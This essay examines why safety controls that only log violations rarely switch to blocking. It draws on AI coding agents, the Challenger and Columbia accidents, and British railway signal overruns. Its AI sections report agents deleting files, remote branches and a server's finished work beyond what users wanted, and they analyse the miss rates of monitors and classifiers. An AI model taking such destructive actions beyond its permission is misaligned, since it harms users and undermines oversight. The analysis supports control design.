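# Why monitoring-only safety controls for AI tend to stay monitoring-only

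## What a monitoring-only control is and why organizations start with one

A monitoring-only control is a safety control that detects and records a violation but does not stop it. A roadside speed camera, for example, photographs a speeding car, and the fine arrives weeks later. Enforcement means that the control itself blocks, pauses or reverses the violating action, as a limiter does when it holds a car to the legal speed. Plenty of safety equipment and security software can run either way, and organizations often install it to record only, planning to turn on blocking later. This switch to enforcement has sometimes taken years or never happened, in fields as different as spaceflight and e-mail security.

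### Four things to do with a bad deletion

The same choice now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by themselves, running commands and changing files as they go. Some of those commands delete things. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gave the cause in its title. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, so a command to delete files in one place can delete files in another. The next month Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and had reportedly wiped a finished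 season.

Suppose a company uses a detector to check its agents' delete commands. Before each command runs, the detector classifies it by whether the user would have wanted it. The company decides separately what happens when a command is classified as unwanted.

The company can let the deletion go ahead and only log it, which helps whoever later has to work out what happened. Engineers often call this shadow mode, particularly when the log also records what the control would have done if it had been live.

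When an agent deletes something, a monitoring-only control can alert a person, but the deletion still goes ahead. Reviewing an agent's actions after it has carried them out is called after-the-fact, offline or asynchronous monitoring. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents and sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company treats monitoring as one part of a broader set of controls. That seems right, because an agent working at the speed TechRadar reported would have finished 28 minutes before such a deadline.

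A control can ask for approval, so that the agent waits until the user clicks yes or no. This is technically enforcement, but it blocks a dangerous action only if the user refuses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study that a research vendor ran for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and they refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than an owner would, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative. Still, a drop of that size within a session suggests that an approval prompt can end up doing little more than recording what the agent does.

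A control can instead block an action such as a deletion before it runs, so no person has to be awake to stop it. Blocking an action need not end the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that vets the agent's riskier commands. When the classifier refuses a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for another way. A human is brought in after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

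One product can use several modes at once. In Claude Code, an administrator's deny and ask rules apply before the classifier runs, while file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for high-impact or irreversible ones. So the question of whether a company has switched often applies to one class of action rather than a whole system.

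### The case for recording first

Developers can't know a new detector's error rates on real work until they run it on real work. The most important error here is the false positive, a legitimate action that the control flags as a violation. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives an example from an automated observer that checks a working AI agent's output. One of its rules looked for repeated boilerplate, a mark of fabricated text. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule misfired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, where the repetition was legitimate. With enforcement on, the same error would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and it raised no flags over the following 26 days.

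Twenty-six days without a flag is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a false alarm on as many as one day in ten. The observer also caught no real violations in that period, so the evidence that it can catch them came from tests with planted faults.

The second reason is that enforcement can interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway through which staff and programs reach AI models from several vendors. The gateway always tracks usage, but enforcement is a separate setting. If an administrator adds a usage limit while enforcement is on, the limit counts everything already used in the current period, so it can immediately cut people off in the middle of their work. New limits therefore go through shadow mode or a small pilot first.

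Organizations also start with monitoring because they have few examples of harm to learn from. Builders need harmful deletions to tune a deletion detector, and those are rare. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted remote branches, the shared copies of work in progress, after misreading an instruction. But Anthropic had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping on which to test its classifier, which missed 17% of them, about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%, and only more recorded cases will narrow that range. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for filtering what agents may be asked and may answer, addresses the same need by requiring a test on a sample of live traffic, a period in shadow mode and a human review before each new policy goes fully live.

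A log does not supply all of this by itself, because it records which deletions were flagged but not whether they were actually wrong. Someone has to review the flagged deletions to determine that. If nobody does, the company can keep logging for a year without learning any more about its error rates.

All these reasons should eventually stop applying. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes the usual path for controls on company AI agents in four stages: observe, shadow, selective enforcement for well-understood actions, and broad enforcement. There is much less agreement on when a control should move from one stage to the next. The security company Trend Micro's setup instructions for intrusion prevention tell administrators to check the events for false positives and switch to Prevent mode "when you are satisfied". That is sensible advice for a careful administrator, but a busy one can put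 off the switch indefinitely. The developers in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* fixed the length of their shadow period before it began, which makes such delay less likely.

### False positives, precision and the break-even rule

Organizations hesitate to block largely because, when violations are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a large company's agents might perform 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful deletions. A detector that catches 95 of the deletions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 actions produces 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the day's 10,094 flags are real, so the detector's precision, the share of flagged actions that are real violations, is 0.94%.

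If the false-positive rate drops to 0.01% and nothing else changes, the detector wrongly flags about 100 actions and the total number of flags falls to 195. Precision rises to about 49%, although the detector is no better at spotting harmful deletions than before.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate near one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before the genuine share fell that low, citing studies of power stations and other industrial plants which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device once half its alarms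 are false.

This means alert mode takes more staff than it appears to. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) assumed that each analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour and calculated that one large network, checked packet by packet with a false-positive rate of 0.37%, would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher acknowledges that counting packets is close to the worst case. But even the company with 10,094 flags a day would need 841 hours of review at the same rate, or about 105 people working eight-hour days. With 195 flags, it would need about two people. If it has 10,094 flags and only two reviewers, its alert mode is effectively record-only mode. *VeriWeave Govern* also warns that when too many cases are sent to people to decide, teams start to bypass the gate or approve cases mechanically.

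Published test scores are a poor guide to a monitor's precision in deployment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that precision depends on how common misuse is, and that benchmark builders set that share far above anything in deployment. In an outside test of Claude Code's auto mode, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers wrote deliberately vague requests and judged 253 resulting actions. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 that overstepped and 22 of the 111 that did not. It missed 81% of the bad actions, yet its precision was 55%, higher than that of the good detector above, because more than half of the actions in the test were bad.

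The next table applies those error rates, and the ones Anthropic itself measured, to the imaginary company, where 100 in a million actions are harmful.

| Error rates | Harmful actions caught | Legitimate actions flagged | Precision | Wrong flags per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 105 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 1 |
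| Anthropic's own test: catches 83%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 2% | 48 |
| Outside test in besthub.dev: catches 19%, wrongly flags 19.8% | 19 | 198,000 | 0.01% | 10,400 |

The bottom two rows describe the same product. Their error rates differ mainly because one set of testers measured false positives on ordinary traffic from Anthropic's staff and misses on real incidents, while the other deliberately wrote ambiguous requests. Anyone deciding whether to block needs error rates measured on their own agents' work, which is the best argument for a recording period.

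Does a precision of 1% mean that the company should not block? Not by itself. Call the harm that a correct block prevents *H*, and the cost of a wrong block *C*. In a day the first detector would make 95 correct blocks, worth 95 × *H*, and 9,999 wrong ones, costing 9,999 × *C*. (The five harmful deletions it misses go through in either mode, so they drop out of the comparison.) Blocking pays when the first amount is larger:

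*H* > *C* × (wrong blocks ÷ correct blocks)

The ratio is about 105 for the first detector and about 1 for the second. If a wrong block delays somebody by a minute, blocking with the first detector saves time overall as long as the average harmful deletion would have wasted more than an hour and three-quarters. Many deletions would waste more than that. If a wrong block halts a payroll run, the average harmful deletion would have to do much more damage to justify blocking.

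*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule for a single decision. If correct decisions cause no loss, blocking is best when the probability of harm exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). This threshold can be far below one half. In Elkan's example, a bank rationally refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Doctors use the same calculation. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. They call the number of false positives worth one true positive an exchange rate, and stress that it varies with the patient and the doctor. For file deletions, a studio with a single copy of a finished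 season would probably accept more false positives to catch one harmful deletion than an engineer whose files are backed up every hour.

Under the rule, lowering *C*, the harm from a wrong block, can make blocking worthwhile even without a better detector. This matters because some detectors cannot improve enough. The misuse-benchmark paper shows that if a monitor gives its maximum score to 0.5% of harmless activity, no threshold can bring its false-positive rate below 0.5% unless it flags nothing. Anthropic worked on *C* instead. A refused agent usually finds another route, so a wrong block leads to about one retry. At 48 wrong blocks for each correct one, blocking is worthwhile if the harmful action would do more damage than 48 retries, as deleting somebody's work easily can.

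### Whose costs count

So far we have assumed that one owner bears both *H* and *C*. Elkan's bank comes close to this, because it annoys the customer when it refuses a good payment and is liable for the loss when it approves a fraudulent one. With Elkan's example figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%. If the law moved the fraud loss to the cardholder and nothing else changed, the bank's best threshold would rise to about 67%. Most of the fraud the bank used to refuse would then go through, even with the same detector and the same fraudsters.

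Something similar probably happens inside organizations. The team that switches the deletion check to enforcement is blamed for every wrong block. The colleague whose work was blocked complains the same day and knows which control caused the problem. Harmful deletions that the check only logged are rarer and may not be discovered for months. They hurt a customer or another department, and the blame could fall on several parties, including the agent and whoever gave it access. If the team bears all the harm from a wrong block but only a tenth of the harm from a missed deletion, its break-even ratio for the first detector rises from 105 to 1,050. The ratio is lower for the company as a whole, and lower still for the public, which also bears losses that the company never pays for. A team can therefore be rational in leaving a control in monitoring mode even when everyone else would be better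 off if it blocked.

This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how blame falls, and incentives can also favor blocking. A team that has just had a public disaster may block far too much. Blocking can also replace something more annoying, as when Anthropic's classifier took over from approval prompts and users got fewer interruptions. But when an ordinary control starts out silent, nobody outside the team notices it until it begins blocking. Before then, its false positives inconvenience no one, so there is little pressure to fix them, and leaving them unfixed gives the team a respectable reason not to start blocking.

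The problem can get worse over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal. A long log of violations without consequences makes this easier. A control may also become a paper control, which exists in documents and passes audits but does not change what happens.

A control can stay in monitoring mode for good reasons. If backups restore a deleted file in seconds, correctly blocking the deletion prevents very little harm, and recording it may be enough. Some wrong blocks are dangerous in themselves, and some detectors will never be accurate enough to use for blocking. It is hard to tell whether a control stays in monitoring mode because blocking would be worse overall for everyone affected, or because nobody weighed the consequences or the people who did were not the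 ones at risk. Where an organization did eventually switch to blocking, it matters whether the detector changed, the consequences of a wrong block changed, or different people became accountable for the harm.

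## The Space Shuttle's O-rings: a launch restriction waived flight after flight

In July 1985 a NASA manager placed a formal restriction on Space Shuttle launches because hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the boosters. He then waived it before each of the next six flights. On the seventh, on January 28, 1986, a seal failed and the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the history of the seals from memos, review charts and testimony. The result is an unusually complete record of a rule that could have stopped launches but ended up being used only to document them.

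### Two rubber rings in a joint

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the edge of one slotted into the other, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary ring. A layer of putty was meant to keep the heat away from both. Crews assembled these "field joints" at the launch site, and a similar joint held the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

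In 1977, four years before the Shuttle first flew, engineers tested the design by filling a case with water under pressure. The joint opened slightly instead of closing, which loosened the rings just when they had to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems, and the design stayed.

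By the end of 1982, Marshall had concluded from further tests that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Program rules required a backup for such parts, so NASA needed a waiver, a recorded decision to proceed despite a rule. Headquarters signed one in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two officials indicated to the Commission that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection. Glynn Lunney, a manager who had also approved the waiver, testified that he still expected two working seals most of the time.

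### From no damage to acceptable damage

On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. No field joint recovered later had deeper erosion of its primary ring. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level Flight Readiness Review before the next launch. These reviews went from the contractor through Marshall to headquarters, so officials there heard mostly what people at the lower levels chose to pass on.

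After a flight in February 1984 came back with two more eroded rings, Thiokol analyzed the problem. It calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held pressure. Marshall concluded in its tracking entry that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". The joint was designed so that gas would never reach the rings, but Marshall was now accepting that gas could burn a third of the way through one.

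The safety margin in that analysis was about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Commission that it was a factor of two and a half. He divided the 0.125 inches of erosion that a ring had survived in a later test by the 0.053 inches seen in flight, which assumes that erosion in flight would never exceed the worst seen so far.

Meanwhile, the test that checked the seals was making the damage more common. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to look for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so they raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. But the higher pressure left holes in the putty, which focused hot gas on the primary ring at ignition. Field joints showed damage on one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen. (The Commission wrote "over half", but its own flight-by-flight table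 lists six.) In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the effect and accepted it because they wanted to be certain that the rings could seal. This was a defensible tradeoff, but it also made finding damage routine.

In January 1985 a Shuttle launched with its seals at 53°F, the coldest of any flight up to then. Soot got past the primary ring in two field joints, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring. An 18-page briefing at Marshall warned that cold made this more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but called the condition acceptable. The version that reached headquarters was a single page and did not mention temperature. One reason given for accepting the risk was redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped relying on more than two years earlier.

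In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, compared with a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches. The gas had also begun to erode the secondary ring.

### The launch constraint and its waivers

This time Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which he also had the authority to waive. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a serious open problem blocked launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next vehicle. Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required him to show, before each flight, that the latest damage was "within our experience base" and that the earlier analysis still held. This was a much weaker test than the written definition, because a flight could pass it even if engineers expected the damage to recur.

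Mulloy did have an argument for flying. He believed that the April nozzle had passed its leak test only because putty had hidden a faulty ring, and that testing at the higher pressure would prevent a repeat. The later flights recorded no more erosion of a secondary ring. They did record a good deal of other damage:

| Launch | Waived? | Seal damage found afterward |
|---|---|---|
| July 29, 1985 | Yes | Heat on one nozzle ring |
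| August 27, 1985 | Yes | Erosion in one nozzle joint |
| October 3, 1985 | Yes | None |
| October 30, 1985 | Yes | Erosion in one nozzle joint, gas past the primary ring in two field joints |
| November 26, 1985 | Yes | Erosion in both nozzle joints |
| January 12, 1986 | Yes | Erosion in one nozzle joint and one field joint, gas past the primary ring in the other nozzle joint |
| January 28, 1986 | No waiver on record | *Challenger* lost |

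The Commission counted six consecutive waivers before *Challenger*, which matches the number of flights. Mulloy and a colleague testified that he had waived the constraint for *Challenger* too, which would make seven. But by then the tracking system listed the problem as closed. In December a Marshall director had wanted old problems closed, and Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close this one, although his team was still working on a fix. When the Commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request and staff entered the closure by mistake. The entry is dated January 23, five days before the launch. As a result, nobody flagged the constraint at the readiness review.

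Few people outside Marshall seem to have known about the constraint. NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to the next management level, but Marshall did not. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any readiness briefing. The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, and the joint that later destroyed *Challenger* was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why Mulloy had not restricted the field joints as well, since the failed prediction for one joint cast doubt on the prediction for the other. He answered that erosion of a secondary ring was new, whereas the field-joint damage was familiar.

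Mulloy was responsible for both the schedule and safety. He would have been blamed for a delay immediately, while a seal failure might never happen. A software team deciding whether to let a control block actions faces the same imbalance between blame for wrong blocks and blame for missed harms.

### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan found in the archives that people had consistently followed an established procedure. She had gone looking for misconduct, and recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". She set out her explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and summarized it in a chapter of a spaceflight history published by NASA (2006).

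She starts from the fact that the Shuttle was an experimental vehicle, regardless of what NASA called it. After every mission, many of its parts showed something unexpected, so an anomaly was not alarming in itself. When engineers first saw erosion, they inspected it, looked for a cause and calculated a safety margin. Once they had accepted that damage, it became the baseline for the next decision. Anyone who later objected to similar damage would also have had to explain why accepting it the first time was wrong.

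The order in which the evidence arrived also misled engineers. When a flight with little or no damage followed a bad one, they concluded that their latest fix had worked. Some of the worst damage came in freak conditions, such as record cold, which they did not expect again. And when damage appeared on flight after flight, it began to seem normal for the joint.

The White House and Congress gave NASA less money than its goals required, and the agency had to keep flying to defend its budget. It stopped for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials might have intervened, but they relied on the booster engineers' analysis and adopted their conclusions. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", which can occur without anyone hiding anything.

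In Vaughan's account, following the rules made things worse, because people who had completed every required review felt that they had done everything possible for safety. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes commissioners treating waivers as arbitrary and reckless when they were a formal NASA procedure. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'," she writes, answering a comparison the physicist Richard Feynman had made as a member of the Commission.

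I would be too generous, though, to call this a case of perfect compliance.

 

Marshall skipped the required report to the next level, nobody tracked the first erosion, and Mulloy's test for a waiver was looser than the written one. None of this disproves Vaughan's main claim that nobody knowingly broke a rule. But some of the rules had loosened along with the standard for the seals.

### Bad management or hindsight?

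The Commission put more of the blame on managers. The evening before the launch, 34 people in three places held a teleconference about the forecast cold. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The Commission believed they did so to accommodate a major customer. It noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time".

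Vaughan and the Commission agree on most of the events but differ on whether other people would have acted differently. If the managers were the problem, NASA could fix it by replacing them and improving its reporting. But if Vaughan is right, honest and capable successors with the same budget, schedule and records would probably drift the same way.

One can object to both accounts that the pattern is visible only in hindsight. According to the Commission, NASA's list of critical items was so long that each problem on it seemed less serious. Most of the anomalies that NASA accepted never destroyed a Shuttle, and those cases get little attention. Vaughan herself warns against judging the decisions by their outcome.

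Some of the warnings were clear at the time. The nozzle O-ring from the April 1985 flight had eroded almost twice as far as the calculated maximum, and everyone involved had that number by July. That same month Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote that if a field joint failed in the same way, it would be a "jump ball" whether it held, and he warned of "loss of human life". Yet in August Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

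The temperature data were also available. On the night before the launch, managers looked only at flights with damaged field joints, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the damaged ones would be well under 1%. All four also came after the increase in leak-test pressure, which may account for some of the difference, but among the fifteen flights at the higher pressure, the chance is still only about 1%. The engineers were already worried about cold, so finding this pattern did not require searching the data afterward. NASA had recorded the damage for years, but no one had done the analysis.

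### Foam strikes on *Columbia*

After *Challenger*, NASA began recording all anomalies so that it could track trends. It also let engineers take part in every level of the readiness review and had an astronaut sign the final approval to launch. It created a safety office at headquarters, but without the direct authority the Commission had recommended. The safety offices at NASA's centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

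In 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, according to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* published by Space.com. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reported that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Shortly after the accident, the Shuttle program manager held up a similar piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

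The foam strike that led to the loss of Columbia in 2003 is a close but not exact parallel to the O-ring failure. Engineers had worried about the O-rings in writing for years, but there was no similar record for the foam. NASA had planned from the start to replace damaged heat-shield tiles, so it treated foam damage as a maintenance issue from the first flight. After the 2003 strike, some engineers asked for satellite images of the wing, and managers turned them down, partly because the engineers hadn't gone through the proper channels. As with Challenger in 1986, engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

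*Columbia* is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it looks, because she wrote most of *History As Cause*, the chapter of the board's report that applies it. Another chapter describes a "pattern of acceptance" that tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification, but its writers worked alongside her. The physical evidence is more independent of her. NASA's records show that the agency kept flying with a known departure from its design, after an accident that should have made it especially wary of doing so.

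NASA then tried again to change its culture, and Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard* notes that the 22 remaining Shuttle flights passed without major incident. This is weak evidence that the changes worked. The program had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely without any improvement.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

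Budget pressure, hierarchy and a history of harmless damage were all present in both NASA accidents, so the two cases are not enough to determine which of Vaughan's causes mattered most. Experiments can isolate the effect of a history of harmless damage. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance prevented a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

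In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Surviving a hazard repeatedly is some reason to think it less dangerous, although often a weak one. The Shuttle's 24 launches without a loss before *Challenger* were statistically compatible with losing as many as one flight in nine. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people who read about near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

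The same researchers found a similar effect with natural hazards. According to a Newswise release on Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin's *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. Because the same team ran these follow-ups, they are weaker evidence than independent replications would be. The choices were also hypothetical, and an engineer who might lose a crew has far more reason to be careful than a volunteer in a study.

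Later work by the group found an exception. In Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The April 1985 nozzle joint fits either description. The backup ring had held, but the primary ring had failed completely and the gas was already burning the only seal left. Boisjoly described it in his memo as a disaster that almost happened, while the reviewers who cleared the next flights treated it more like one that did not happen.

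## Railway signals passed at danger: from counting to automatic braking

When a train runs past a red signal, railway staff call it a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. Most SPADs are near misses in which the train stops shortly beyond the signal and hits nothing. British designers normally leave about 180 metres of clear track beyond a signal, known as the overlap, and a driver who brakes slightly late rarely reaches the end of it.

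Britain's railways carefully counted signals passed at danger (SPADs). After each one, managers interviewed the driver and investigators graded it on an eight-step scale, from an overrun of up to 25 yards to a fatal accident. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* put the total at more than 500 a year around 2001, down from an earlier 771.

Drivers also got a warning from the Automatic Warning System, which British Rail had been installing since the 1950s. A horn sounds in the cab as the train approaches any signal that is not green, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. But pressing the button cancels the braking even if the signal is red, and the horn is the same for yellow as for red. Drivers on busy lines press the button many times a day, almost always correctly.

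### Eight warnings at SN109

Signal SN109 stood on a gantry about two miles west of Paddington station in London. A bridge and the equipment for overhead electric wires partly hid it from approaching drivers, and its red lamp sat to the left of the others instead of in line with them. Between August 1993 and August 1998, drivers passed it at red eight times, and none of those trains hit anything.

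Britain had around 40,000 signals, so at 500 to 771 SPADs a year the average signal would have had one every 50 to 80 years. SN109 had more than one a year, so the log showed that it was an exceptionally bad signal, even allowing for its busy location.

The eight SPADs at SN109 without a collision were very little evidence that the signal was safe. Of the several thousand SPADs in Britain between 1989 and 1999, at least seven led to fatal collisions, or very roughly one in a thousand. Even if a SPAD at SN109 had been ten times as likely to lead to one, there would still have been a 92% chance of eight SPADs without a fatal collision.

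Several groups at Railtrack, the private company that had taken over the track from British Rail, discussed SPADs around Paddington, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into the crash, found that their work was disjointed and achieved little. After a collision at nearby Royal Oak in 1995, investigators had called for an assessment of the risks of the track layout, and Cullen criticized Railtrack's persistent failure to carry out such assessments. Railtrack also failed to convene a signal sighting committee, a small panel that goes out to check what drivers can see. In 1998 Alison Forster, the safety director of the train company First Great Western, wrote to Railtrack asking what it would do about SN109, and never got an adequate answer.

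Railtrack's handling of signal SN109 only partly resembles the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. NASA's engineers analyzed the O-ring damage and persuaded themselves that it was acceptable. Nobody at Railtrack seems to have made that judgment about the eight SPADs. The people who discussed SN109 mostly agreed that it was a problem, but no one person had to fix it by a particular date.

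On the morning of October 5, 1999, a Thames Trains commuter service passed signal SN109 at red while travelling at about 40 mph. The driver had cancelled the warning horn. Roughly half a kilometre later, at Ladbroke Grove, the train collided almost head-on with a First Great Western express. Turner (2024), writing for the rail regulator, reports 31 dead and more than 400 injured.

The commuter train's driver, who was among the dead, had been driving alone for 13 days. *Taking control*, by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, reports that his trainer had told him the signals at Paddington were tricky and to count them from left to right to find his own. Nobody had told him about SN109's record. Cullen concluded that the driver probably thought the signal was clear, because it was hard to see and low sun was shining on the lamps.

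Another control, a real-time alert, showed signallers at a control center in Slough on their screens that the train had passed SN109. They were used to waiting to see whether a driver would stop, because drivers nearly always did. They turned a signal to red in front of the express too late for it to stop.

### The price of automatic train protection

Equipment that would have stopped the train already existed. With automatic train protection (ATP), transmitters on the track tell a computer on the train how far it is to the next point where it must stop. The computer works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time:

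maximum speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance left)

For a train that can slow by 0.7 metres per second every second, the limit is about 84 mph with a kilometre to go and about 42 mph with 250 metres to go. If the train goes too far above this falling limit, the computer applies the brakes, and the driver can't cancel the braking by pressing a button out of habit.

The push to install ATP across Britain came from the inquiry into the Clapham Junction collision of December 1988, which killed 35 people. A wiring fault caused the collision, so ATP would not have prevented it, but the inquiry looked at railway safety more widely, noted a run of SPADs and recommended ATP for the whole network within five years. British Rail accepted the recommendation and began trials on two routes, Paddington to Bristol and Marylebone to Aylesbury.

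It then worked out what a national system would cost. The figure usually cited from its 1994 report is about £14 million for each death prevented. British officials at the time valued preventing a road death at around £1 million, and the railways were willing to spend two or three times that to avoid accidents with many victims. In a written answer printed in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, the transport secretary Brian Mawhinney said that accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The government dropped the national plan.

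False positives, which made the software team in the first section hesitate to block, hardly mattered for ATP. Braking a train unnecessarily delays it by a few minutes, and a train approaching a red signal too fast is almost always a real hazard. The obstacle was the cost of the equipment, much of which had to be installed on trains. After privatization in the mid-1990s, Railtrack owned the track while separate companies ran the trains, so Railtrack and the train companies would each have had to pay for equipment that was useless unless the other also paid.

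When two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, the route out of Paddington had Automatic Train Protection (ATP) from the trial and the express had it on board, but the commuter train did not. Thames Trains had commissioned a study of whether to install ATP, which found that the benefits would not cover the cost. Cullen's inquiry agreed that ATP would have prevented the crash, but also accepted that a cost-benefit analysis did not support fitting it to those trains.

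Buying the equipment wasn't always enough, either. In September 1997 an express on the same line passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had ATP, but the system was switched off, and the train's warning horn was also out of order.

### A cheaper brake

While ATP stalled, engineers developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which applies the brakes at fixed points instead of calculating a safe speed all the way to the signal. One of its two parts is at the signal itself, where radio loops between the rails switch on whenever the signal is red and trigger the emergency brakes of any train that passes over them.

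The second part is a speed trap before the signal. When the train passes over the first of two loops, an onboard timer starts and runs for about one second. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. The speed limit is the distance between the loops divided by the timer setting, so loops 18 metres apart set a limit of about 40 mph.

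Automatic braking would probably have been enough at SN109. At an ordinary emergency braking rate, a train travelling at 40 mph stops in less than 200 metres, and the commuter train had about 500 metres in which to stop.

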